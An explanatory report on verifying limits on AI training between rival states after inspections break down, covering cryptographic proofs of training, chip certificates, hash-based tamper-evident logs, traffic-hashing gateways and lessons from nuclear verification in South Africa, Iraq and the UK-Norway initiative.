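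Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would reduce the cost by combining proofs with random sampling. They estimate that 1,024 chips could process a billion equations a second. An exact proof of one step for a model with 405 billion weights would contain about 5.5 × 10^18 equations and take 174 years. They would instead test 4,605 random entries in most of the large matrix products. If at least 1% of the entries in one of them are wrong, the chance of missing them all is

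0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20.

This brings the time for one step down to about seven hours and the cost to $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a $100 million training run would still cost $1.4 billion, so the verifier would also sample the steps and mostly check small pieces of them, for about $326,000 in total. Fixing the order of arithmetic and computing hashes during training would cost between $2 million and $10 million.

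Sampling works well against large violations but can miss small ones. If the verifier checked 1,000 steps, a prover that had corrupted 1% of all training steps would escape detection with a probability of about 0.00004, but a prover that had corrupted a single step would escape 99% of the time. Missing one step matters little for a limit on total computation, since one step uses very little of it. It could matter more for a ban on certain data, if a small amount of that data were enough to do harm.

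Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable demonstration to take about three years. They think the greatest risk is the backward pass, the part of each training step that calculates the changes to the weights. Nobody has produced a cryptographic proof of this calculation for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic, and if that is impossible, the researchers would have to redesign the system. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each word. Many of the most capable models depend on at least one of these.

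### Certificates signed by the chips

A certificate would take much less computation than a cryptographic proof, because the chip only has to sign a record of work it is already doing. Baker and colleagues describe certificates that would confirm which code and data produced a model, or which model produced a given text. Secure boot might prevent the prover from deleting certificates or declining to make them. Developers have released a limited open-source version of these certificates.

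The verifier would have to trust the chips, and their security record is poor. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products for confidential computing and related security functions. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

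### What each method needs after a rupture

A zero-knowledge proof requires the least from the verifier. The prover could send a file of about a megabyte by email or through a third state's embassy. The verifier does not have to trust the prover's chips or the messenger, since altering the file would make the proof fail. Other governments could check the same file themselves instead of taking either rival's word for the result. Everyone still has to trust the underlying cryptography. Xia and colleagues note that proofs built on hashes are thought likely to withstand quantum computers, which could break those built on elliptic curves.

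But only a proof of the complete run is that independent, and producing one takes too much computation to be practical. The design from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which needs less computation, also relies on network taps that the verifier installs between the prover's servers. Without the taps, the prover could invent consistent records of computations that never took place. The verifier would also lose the simplest way to detect extra training steps, which is to count the exchanges between servers and compare the total with the declared number of steps.

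The random sampling could continue without direct contact. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the two sides could agree beforehand on a public source of random numbers and use it to choose the steps. The prover would have to publish its commitments before each number appeared.

Recomputation is harder to continue after a rupture, because someone has to re-run secret code on secret data. The verifier could no longer reach a trusted cluster on the prover's territory, and the prover would be unlikely to send its weights to one on the verifier's territory. The best remaining option is a cluster in a neutral country, if both sides had built it beforehand and would still send staff to guard it. Transport would be easier, since sixty pairs of checkpoints from the model with 405 billion weights come to about 97 terabytes, which a courier could carry on a few dozen hard drives at most.

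Certificates are as easy to share as proofs, but they become weaker evidence once inspectors can no longer check the chips for tampering. A certificate signed during inspections is stronger evidence than one signed a year later, when the prover has had time to extract the keys.

### What a valid proof cannot rule out

All three methods test whether a declaration is correct, but none shows that the prover has declared every run. Suppose the prover uses half of the example site to train a weather model, declares the run and sends a valid proof. It can use the other 50,000 chips to finish a secret run of 10^26 operations in 58 days without invalidating that proof.

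Proofs about finished models have a similar gap. zkLLMPoT prevents the developer from swapping models after seeing the auditor's text, but a state that wanted to appear less advanced could commit to a weak model and keep a stronger one secret.

The verifier still needs compute accounting to detect undeclared work at known sites. After a rupture it gets no new meter readings, but it can use the last chip count to calculate the most work the chips could have done. If the prover then proves that the chips did nearly that much declared work, they had little capacity left for anything else.

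For this to work, the prover must show that it did the computations during the period in question and did not take them from an old stockpile. Baker and colleagues suggest making the computations depend on a number that the verifier supplies and that the prover could not have known earlier. After a rupture between the states, a public random number could serve the same purpose.

Under a plain limit on training, a cheating state would understate its declared work, but here it would exaggerate that work to hide a secret run. It could submit the same job twice or pad its code with calculations it never performs. The verifier can look for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be harder to detect. A secret gain in the chips' efficiency would also leave room for hidden work, as it does when inspectors rely on power meters.

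None of these methods can detect hidden sites, because the prover sends nothing about them. The verifier still has to rely on satellites, sales records and intelligence to find them.

### Why a hostile state might still send proofs

A state that has openly abandoned the agreement has no reason to prove anything, but one that expels inspectors may still want its rival to keep to the limits. It may fear that the inspectors are spies, or that their reports will help the rival choose targets. Sending proofs would let it keep its side of the agreement without admitting anyone. Russia showed that such a partial break is possible when it revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty but went on sharing data from its nuclear monitoring stations.

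Proofs could also help a state answer a false accusation about a known site, or reassure third countries that supply it with chips or are considering sanctions. Sending them would reveal little. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, outsiders could infer only the model's approximate size and number of layers. The state would probably demand the same proofs in return, and it could threaten to stop sending its own, much as Iran threatened to delete the recordings from the IAEA's cameras.

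A state would have to prepare before relations broke down if it wanted to be able to prove a training run later. During training, the developer has to fix the order of arithmetic operations, save checkpoints and publish hashes, and accept an overhead of 2% to 10%. Otherwise, even a state that wants to show it has complied may be unable to prove what it trained.

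## Tamper-evident logs and sealed records for later checking

A developer that publishes hashes during training commits to its checkpoints and data. A state could also commit to job logs, meter readings, chip purchases and traffic in and out of its data centres. The verifier would hold only the hashes and could ask for the records months or years later. The log would be tamper-evident because the verifier could detect any change to an old entry.

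### Chains and trees

A large site produces too many records for the verifier to keep a separate hash of each. If each of the example site's 100,000 chips wrote one log entry an hour, the site would produce 876 million entries a year. Engineers can use a hash chain or hash tree to reduce these entries to a single hash.

In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the latest hash depends on the whole history. Altering a March entry later, or inserting a new one beside it, changes every hash that follows. But to check one March entry against December's hash, an inspector has to recompute every hash in between.

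A Merkle tree makes single entries much quicker to check. It joins the hashes in pairs, then joins the results the same way until only one top hash remains. Suppose four weekly logs have the hashes 14, 52, 37 and 86. A toy rule for joining two hashes is to multiply the left one by 7 and the right one by 3, add the results and keep the last two digits.

- Weeks 1 and 2: 7 × 14 + 3 × 52 = 254, which gives 54.
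- Weeks 3 and 4: 7 × 37 + 3 × 86 = 517, which gives 17.
- Top hash: 7 × 54 + 3 × 17 = 429, which gives 29.

The prover hands over the top hash, 29, and keeps the logs. A year later the verifier asks for week 3. The prover sends that log along with 86, the hash for week 4, and 54, the joint hash for weeks 1 and 2. The verifier hashes the log and gets 37, hashes that together with 86, then hashes the result together with 54. This gives 29, so the log is the one the prover committed to. If the prover had altered the log so that its hash was 38, the top hash would have been 50. The verifier learns nothing about what the chips did in the other three weeks.

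A hash with only 100 possible values would be easy to cheat, because a forger could try small changes until one produced the matching hash. A typical real hash is 256 bits long, which makes this infeasible. The proof also stays short as the tree grows. A tree with 876 million entries has 30 levels, so the prover would send 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, less than a kilobyte in total.

A hash hides a record only if nobody can guess what the record contains. In *The Anthropic "Breakthrough" Cryptanalytic Nothingburger* (2026), Gagliardoni describes how cryptographers who knew of an unpublished paper posted a hash of its title as proof. Within minutes, others found the title by hashing likely titles until one matched. A log entry containing only a chip's daily operation count would be just as easy to guess. The prover should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and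 reveal that number only with the record.

### A gateway that hashes all traffic

A prover that writes its own logs can leave out a secret run and commit to the falsified logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes using network taps on the cables to hash everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. If the prover trained a secret model and sent it out over those cables, the taps would record hashes that the prover might later have to explain.

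Taps could also sit closer to the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that tapping individual chips would be very difficult, while taps farther out see less of the work. The gateway sees only what crosses the boundary of the site. It would handle outgoing traffic as follows:

1. It overwrites parts of each data packet that the prover could use for hidden messages, such as port numbers, with random values. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
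2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which makes it hard to send a message through their timing.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

Optical splitters copy the light in a fibre, so the prover can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered the hashes on the way. The two states therefore do not need a processor that both trust.

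The prover stores the full data. When the verifier picks a hash, the prover sends the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that it produces the same traffic. Enough successful checks would leave little chip time for undeclared work.

To estimate the storage, *Fingerprinting* assumes 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with a separate packet of about 200 bytes for every token. In a year the site sends

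2 × 10^8 packets a second × 31.5 million seconds = 6.3 × 10^15 packets.

The verifier would store 32 bytes for each packet, or about 200 petabytes in total, and the prover 200 bytes, or about 1,260 petabytes. The prover would need 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes, which at €500 each would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These figures are deliberately pessimistic. If the gateway hashed 100 packets at a time, the verifier's storage would fall to two petabytes.

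Hashing more tokens together also makes it harder to work out the contents from the hash. A packet with one token has only about 200,000 possible contents, so the verifier could hash them all and read the prover's traffic. One specialised chip could try about 5 × 10^20 possibilities in a month, enough to recover plausible sequences of up to about seven tokens. *Fingerprinting* therefore suggests putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

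The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, so someone has to check for hidden cables, radio transmitters and signals sent along power lines. *Fingerprinting* leaves that physical monitoring to others. It estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Even a well-guarded gateway would leak. Because re-run answers do not always match exactly, a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At the example site that comes to

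100,000 chips × 2,000 tokens × 0.1 bits = 20 million bits a second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under five days. This is a worst case, with every chip answering customers at full speed and the prover controlling all the answers. Making the chips' results exactly repeatable would close most of this gap.

### How many records to sample

The verifier can sample these records as it would sample segments of a training run. If a fraction p of the records is false, a random sample of k records includes at least one false record with probability

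1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96%. The result doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 samples give the same probability for a year's traffic as for a day's.

Sampling is a good way to catch a secret service that runs all year, but it is poor at catching the export of a single model, because the prover may need to falsify far less than 0.1% of the year's records. A one-terabyte model disguised as answers to customers would make up about 0.00008% of the 1,260 petabytes. The same 3,200 samples would have only about a 0.25% chance of finding a false record, and the verifier would need almost four million samples to raise that chance to 95%.

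### Declarations opened in stages

A state may refuse to declare its sites because an enemy could use the list to choose targets. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose a solution for North Korea's nuclear weapons. North Korea would write a complete declaration at the start but hand over only the top hash of a Merkle tree. It would then reveal the declaration one site at a time as talks progressed, and inspectors would check each site.

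The tree covers the whole map, with one entry for each of the 7 × 60 × 6 × 60 = 151,200 points on a grid with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart. Each entry holds a commitment either to a site or to the statement that there is none. Philippe and colleagues expect only 100 to 200 real sites. If the United States suspected an undeclared one, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea could open that entry without revealing any other. If the entry showed no site, North Korea would have to admit inspectors to show that nothing forbidden was happening there.

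A state can reveal each entry in several layers. North Korea might first reveal a site's type and status, together with a hash of its inventory, and then reveal the inventory just before an inspection. The entry would also include a random number supplied by the other side, which proves that North Korea wrote the entry after receiving the number. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs that a state's warheads comply with a treaty.

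A similar declaration could list data centres and their chips. If a satellite search flagged 500 suspicious buildings, the prover could open the entries for those buildings without admitting inspectors. An empty entry would show only that the prover claimed to have no data centre or chips there, but a later inspection could disprove that claim.

If talks collapse, the verifier has only a hash of the records and whatever the prover has already opened. That protects the prover, but it also leaves the prover with the only copy of the unopened records, which it could destroy. To guard against that, the two states could deposit an encrypted copy in a neutral country, though they would have to agree on who held the key. If only the prover held it, the records would survive but nobody else could read them. If the neutral state and the verifier each held half, they could open the records without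 the prover's consent, so a prover that feared spying would probably refuse. Splitting the key between the prover and the neutral state would reassure the prover but would again let it block any check.

### South Africa's fifteen years of records

Inspectors have reconstructed a secretive state's past from its archives at least once. South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and that November an IAEA team began checking whether it had declared all its nuclear material. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built and then destroyed nuclear weapons. The IAEA added weapons experts to the team, as von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995) recount in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*.

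The team needed to know how much enriched uranium South Africa had produced. According to inspectors' recollections published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, the enrichment operators had kept 15 years of detailed records only because they had not followed their own rules. One inspector worked out the plant's operating history from these records, estimated its losses and calculated how much it could reasonably have produced. The inspector gave this figure before seeing South Africa's declaration, so the declared amount could not influence it. The FBI and agencies in other countries tested samples of the records' paper to find out when it had been made, and the dates matched.

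The IAEA welcomed the records in 1992 but also asked for access to sites, because the records were not enough on their own. South Africa let the team into every place the team named. Von Baeckmann and colleagues write that inspectors compared the records with the nuclear material itself. According to *South Africa* (2023), a summary in an online archive, the country said it had already destroyed some of the evidence, namely the weapons' drawings and software.

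Inspectors would find AI logs harder to authenticate than paper records, because a laboratory can estimate the age of paper, but anyone can write a log file today and date it 2024. The forged file would not match a hash of the original log that the verifier received in 2024. South Africa's government also wanted the inspectors to succeed, which a verifier cannot expect from a state that has just expelled its inspectors.

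### After the inspectors leave

After the rupture, the prover still can't change logs undetected if the verifier already holds their hashes. It can rewrite only what it has logged since it last handed over hashes. With handovers every 30 days, it could leave the agreement just before one and rewrite the whole month's logs, long enough for the example site to finish a run of 10^26 operations. With hourly handovers, it could rewrite at most an hour of logs, in which time the site performs about 1.4 × 10^23 operations.

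Later hashes are much weaker evidence. The gateway is in the prover's building, so the prover can disconnect it, or send secret traffic through a new cable while the gateway keeps sending the verifier normal-looking hashes. The prover could also now use a hard drive to remove a model that it had trained in secret but could not export past the gateway.

A state that wanted to reassure others could keep making commitments on its own. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how a state without a treaty partner could demonstrate a limit on its missiles by publishing a protected declaration, using a public random number to select some of its silos, and showing passing satellites that those silos are empty. Satellites can't see whether a chip is idle, so a state limiting its AI would have less to show. But its published hashes would still make any later change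 to its account detectable, and inspectors could compare that account with any surviving meter readings.

The prover may also destroy the records and blame a fire. An agreement could say in advance that missing records count as a violation, which would give an honest state a strong reason to keep several copies. A guilty state might still delete everything, because being suspected could harm it less than being proven guilty.

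### What late detection deters

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a US-Chinese agreement under which laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters must keep tamper-evident records. A joint body would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. Daley asks whether the body would detect a violation soon enough to be useful.

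A rough calculation shows how delay weakens the threat. Suppose that the records would expose a violation with a probability of 96%, and that a government treats a loss one year away as 10% less serious than a loss today. If the records are opened after five years, the penalty has 0.9^5, or 59%, of its original weight. It must then be at least

1 / (0.96 × 0.59) ≈ 1.8

times as large as the gain from cheating. If the government sees only one chance in four that anyone will ever open the records, the penalty must be about seven times the gain. After a rupture that chance depends largely on the government itself, since it holds the records.

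Other states must also still be able to impose the penalty. Daley notes that a large enough lead in AI might bring a lasting and decisive advantage, and a state that expected such an advantage would have little reason to fear an archive. Seismologists did not find the 26 Soviet tests they had missed until after the Soviet Union broke up, when no Soviet government was left to punish.

Late detection deters a government more if it expects to need something from its rivals, such as an end to sanctions or a new agreement, because the rivals can demand the records first. Later checking also helps states that have kept their promises. When the IAEA tried to reconstruct what Iran had built without inspectors watching, it needed Iran's production records. Hashes from that period would have let the IAEA rule out later changes to the records, though not prove that they were true.

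### When the cryptography ages

These records must stay reliable for years while mathematicians and AI systems look for ways to break the cryptography they rely on. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

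Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, widely used for digital signatures and for agreeing on encryption keys. The US National Security Agency had told organisations to look for such curves, while accepting longer ones and an older method, RSA, as stopgaps. But Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London said the next day, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, that nothing public showed which explanation was right; the companies' statement did not settle the question.

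If Valsorda is right, signed logs are in more danger than plain hashes, because someone who could forge signatures could fabricate a log, and a prover could disown a genuine one by calling it a forgery. A hash that the verifier received in person, or that newspapers printed on a known date, doesn't depend on a signature. In *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*, from October, Valsorda (2026) still considered the common SHA-2 family of hashes sound. The parts of the agency's advice that he quotes in December concern signatures, certificates and key exchange.

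Hashes can also fail if a prover finds a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash. The prover could then commit to two versions of a record at once and later reveal whichever suited it. Finding a collision for a 256-bit hash by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts, which would take a million of the specialised chips described above about 54 billion years. But mathematicians can find shortcuts, as they did for the older hash SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues point out that experts had expected that failure for many years. A collision attack alone does not let a prover replace a record it committed to honestly, because that requires finding a second file that matches an existing hash, which is much harder.

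If a spy copies encrypted records held in a neutral country, nobody can recall the copy. The spy could read everything in it if the states had exchanged the key with a method that later failed. Valsorda expects ordinary secret-key encryption to remain safe, so the states could reduce this risk by delivering the key by hand.

While everyone still trusts the old hash, the prover can renew its commitment by hashing the same records with a newer function and handing over the result. Philippe and colleagues also suggest combining two hash functions from the start, one chosen by each side, so that the commitment holds as long as either function remains secure.

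The new standards may also need replacing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using one of the company's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its own standards but wants cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

If the agreement breaks down, the verifier cannot renew a commitment by itself because it doesn't have the records. A neutral state holding the encrypted files could compute new hashes of them without being able to read them, if the prover had committed to those files and their key beforehand. Without such a deposit, only the prover can renew the commitment, so the two states would do better to combine two hash functions while the agreement still holds.

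## Fear of espionage and devices that limit what inspectors learn

A hash lets a state delay showing its records, but the verifier learns nothing about compliance until somebody examines them. At that point the state risks exposing its secrets to a rival. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons.

### Too little access and too much

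Their argument has five steps:

1. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain from a deal that saved the money and left their relative strength unchanged.
2. Either could cheat in secret, so neither will hold back unless it is likely to catch the other cheating.
3. A state can make its own cheating easy to detect by letting inspectors in. Fear of cheating therefore can't by itself explain why deals are rare.
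4. Inspectors also learn things that would help in a war, such as where defences are weak or which officials might change sides.
5. A deal therefore needs enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that the verifier would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states make no deal.

Some invented numbers show how the two limits work. Suppose that the prover gains 3 points if it cheats and escapes detection, and loses 7 if the verifier catches it. Cheating does not pay if

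7p ≥ 3(1 − p),

where p is the probability of detection, so the verifier needs enough access to raise p to 0.3. Suppose also that the deal is worth 10 points to the verifier, while attacking the prover is worth 6, plus 1 for every 0.1 of p, because the same visits reveal targets. The verifier would then rather attack once p exceeds 0.4. Any access that puts p between 0.3 and 0.4 suits both sides. If the visits revealed twice as much about targets, the verifier would rather attack once p exceeded 0.2, and no level of access would work.

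When satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough, states don't need inspectors and so don't have to fear that inspectors will spy on them. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit aircraft, because inspectors would have had to search civilian factories. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how small its military stocks were.

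Coe and Vaynman expect verification to be hardest when the item an agreement limits resembles civilian goods or shares a building with other secrets. Both conditions apply to AI chips, and Daley points out that a single cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

### Soviet objections to inspection

The Soviet Union cited espionage when it rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights, and again when it opposed compulsory inspections under a test ban. The same objection led to the 1963 deadlock over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year.

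Coe and Vaynman give good reasons to think the fear of espionage was real. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, which could not expose military sites on its own territory. In a top secret paper of 1963, US officials judged that Moscow mainly feared that inspectors would find targets for an attack on its forces. American officials worried about their own secrets too. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also reveal more about the United States. Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse.

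Much of this evidence consists of public Soviet statements and American judgements about Soviet motives, and a government with violations to hide would have made the same complaint. Soviet leaders came to think the danger was smaller than their generals claimed. According to memoirs and Politburo accounts, they concluded in the mid-1980s that the military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

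Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that domestic opposition blocks agreements only because no safe form of monitoring would satisfy the hawks. The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests is a counterexample, because seismometers abroad exposed few other secrets, yet some US officials resisted their evidence because they wanted to go on testing. Panda (2026) likewise finds in *Trust, but P(verify)* that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

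### How UN inspectors helped to spy on Iraq

In Iraq, the fear of espionage proved justified. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM came to believe that Iraq was hiding weapons, and found that the forces responsible for hiding them also guarded President Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs.

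*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), in the Washington Post, reported that inspectors carried commercial radio scanners into Iraq in 1996 and 1997 and sent the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that relayed the signals to its National Security Agency. It gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his deputy the parts that concerned weapons and kept the rest. The rest included material that might help it to undermine Saddam, although US officials said that material had proved of little use. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States.

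Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites press reports that the intelligence helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. UNSCOM's staff left Iraq just before those strikes, but Lippman and Gellman saw signs that the radio monitoring continued. A prover therefore has reason to fear equipment that inspectors leave behind, because it may keep collecting intelligence after inspections break down.

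Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to revive them later. Coe and Vaynman write that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites such as presidential palaces and the offices of Saddam's security service. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. These recordings are better evidence of fear of espionage than the Soviet statements, because the speakers were not addressing foreigners.

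A UN panel later urged UNSCOM to use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Using UN employees would have made it harder for a government to plant an agent like the Pentagon intelligence operative who, TIME magazine reported, entered Iraq with a UN team in March 1998. But it would not have prevented the radio operation, which Rolf Ekeus, then UNSCOM's chairman, approved in 1996.

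### What hostility and better analysis change

As relations worsen, the verifier wants more access because undetected cheating would do it more harm, but the prover will tolerate less because the verifier is more likely to use what it learns against the prover. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam while it demanded entry to his palaces. In November 2026, Iran refused to discuss inspections while under threat of attack.

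In Coe and Vaynman's model, an inspected state that shuts out the inspectors becomes as safe as it was before it admitted them. But real inspectors remember what they saw, and a floor plan can help an attacker for years. A state that expects the agreement to break down should therefore treat everything it reveals as permanently exposed, even though the reassurance this gives the other side may last only weeks.

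Daley argues that AI makes the problem worse, because better analysis of monitoring data exposes more secrets as well as more violations. Routine reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The verifier could combine such reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and could analyse them again years later with better tools. Daley expects a vicious circle in which the prover shares less, so the verifier becomes less certain and demands more.

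Daley offers no measurements, and better analysis does not necessarily leave less room for agreement. If it doubled both the violations and the secrets that each visit exposed, the verifier could make half as many visits and neither side would be worse off. The room shrinks only if leaks grow faster than detection. They might, because compliance is a narrow question, while the verifier can use stored data to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the prover released it.

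Daley proposes separating the answer about compliance from all other information, and letting the prover check what the monitors collect, keep and pass on. The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed something similar. The Soviet Union built the banned SS-20 missile in the same factory as the SS-25, which looked like it but was permitted. The United States devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the factory was an SS-20 without revealing the details of the SS-25.

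### From a measurement to a green light

Nuclear warheads need a stricter filter. Inspectors who verify that a state is dismantling warheads must know that a sealed container holds a real one, but they must not learn how to build it. An information barrier measures the object and gives only an agreed answer. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes one that the two countries began developing in 2007:

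1. A germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays that come from the container. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies.
2. An electronic unit checks whether these energies match the declared material.
3. A green light shows that the material is present. A red light shows that it is absent or that there is too little of it.
4. The unit immediately deletes the measurements.

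A later version tests for weapons-grade plutonium, which consists mostly of the isotope plutonium-239. The exact mix may be secret, so the device checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. If the threshold were 10, samples with ratios of 12 and 16 would both produce a green light, so the inspectors could not tell them apart.

The host must be sure that the box contains no hidden memory or transmitter that could carry the measurements away, and the inspectors must be sure that it contains no hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is in the container. Either side could tamper with the box while examining it alone. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston add that information barriers make inspection equipment much more complex, and so harder for either side to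 approve.

Norway and Britain responded by designing the box together, using ordinary commercial parts in modules that were easy to replace. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then take the removed one apart. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data.

A red light is harder to deal with. The box has deleted its measurements, so the inspectors cannot tell whether the host cheated or the detector was badly placed. They can only repeat the test or ask for more access.

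### Trials between allies

The two countries tested their prototypes in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland and Britain played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. Torland's staff searched the inspectors with a metal detector and reviewed their notes, which the inspectors had to write on numbered pads. Both prototypes worked. But the host supplied all the equipment used in the high-security area, and the exercise left out the step in which inspectors would check that equipment for tampering.

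A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, went less well. The British hosts were told to put security first and to help only when asked. They gave the Norwegian inspectors no building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors could not work out how someone might divert material, and wondered whether the host could fake the measurement. They left with an incomplete picture of the site, even though their hosts were allies with nothing to hide.

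The teams measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and tested an improved version on standard samples in 2014. By 2015 the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. After eight years of work, the two countries were still studying how to interpret its result when they did not already know what was in the container.

### A test that never records the secret

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, avoids electronic measurement altogether. It borrows the idea of a zero-knowledge proof and applies it to a physical object. The host has to show that a warhead is identical to a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, perhaps because the inspectors picked it from a deployed missile. Neutrons sent through a warhead would form an image, much as X-rays do, and that image would be secret. The test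 therefore works like this:

1. The host secretly loads two sets of detectors with the negative of the reference warhead's image. The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics.
2. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind which warhead.
3. Neutrons pass through both warheads and add the real image to the negative.
4. If the two warheads are identical, every detector ends with about the same number of bubbles and the inspectors see a blank picture.

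The simulations used a total of 5,000 bubbles per detector. Suppose 1,200 neutrons should register behind a dense part of the warhead and 3,500 behind a thin part. The host loads the first detector with 3,800 bubbles and the second with 1,500, so that both end at 5,000. A fake made of lighter material might let 1,900 neutrons through the dense part, which would bring that detector to 5,700. Chance variation is about √5,000, or 71, so the inspectors would notice the extra 700.

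A cheating host could instead load 3,100 bubbles to match the fake warhead. But the inspectors might put that set behind the real warhead, where the detector would end at 4,300, revealing the cheating. The host has a 50% chance of avoiding detection once and about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row. Glaser (2015) gives the inspectors' confidence as 50% after one round and at least 95% after five.

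The method will pass a fake warhead if the reference warhead is an identical fake. If an honest host positions a warhead badly, the picture will not be blank and may reveal part of the warhead's outline.

The 2014 results came from computer simulations. That September, Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, held a tabletop exercise to study how the method might be used in arms control. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated with real neutrons and bubble detectors that the technique can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different method that also checks which isotopes an object contains. It scrambles the result with a physical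 version of a hash, again without electronics or software.

### A guarded room for AI records

Bubble detectors cannot check an AI model, because the secret is a file that someone has to load into a computer to re-run the training. The barrier that limits what inspectors learn therefore has to surround the computer, as it would in a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues include building such clusters in their list of remaining tasks.

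The two sides could divide control, with the verifier supplying the machines and the prover guarding the room. The verifier would seal its servers. The prover would shield the room against radio signals, keep it disconnected from any network and search everyone who came out. The prover's staff would bring in the training records on encrypted drives. The machines would compare the records with the hashes the prover had handed over earlier, re-run the chosen segments and report whether the results matched. The prover would then destroy the drives and the machines' memory before anyone removed the machines.

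This arrangement eases both trust problems of the information barrier. The verifier can believe the answer because it chose the machines, and the prover doesn't have to trust the machines because only the answer leaves the room. The two sides would still have to inspect the device that carries the answer out, but it could be as simple as a lamp on a timer. Without the timer, a rigged machine could leak information by varying how long it took to reply.

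Limiting the output protects a large model very well. An 810-gigabyte model contains about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a verifier receiving 1,000 answers a day would need almost 18 million years to extract the model.

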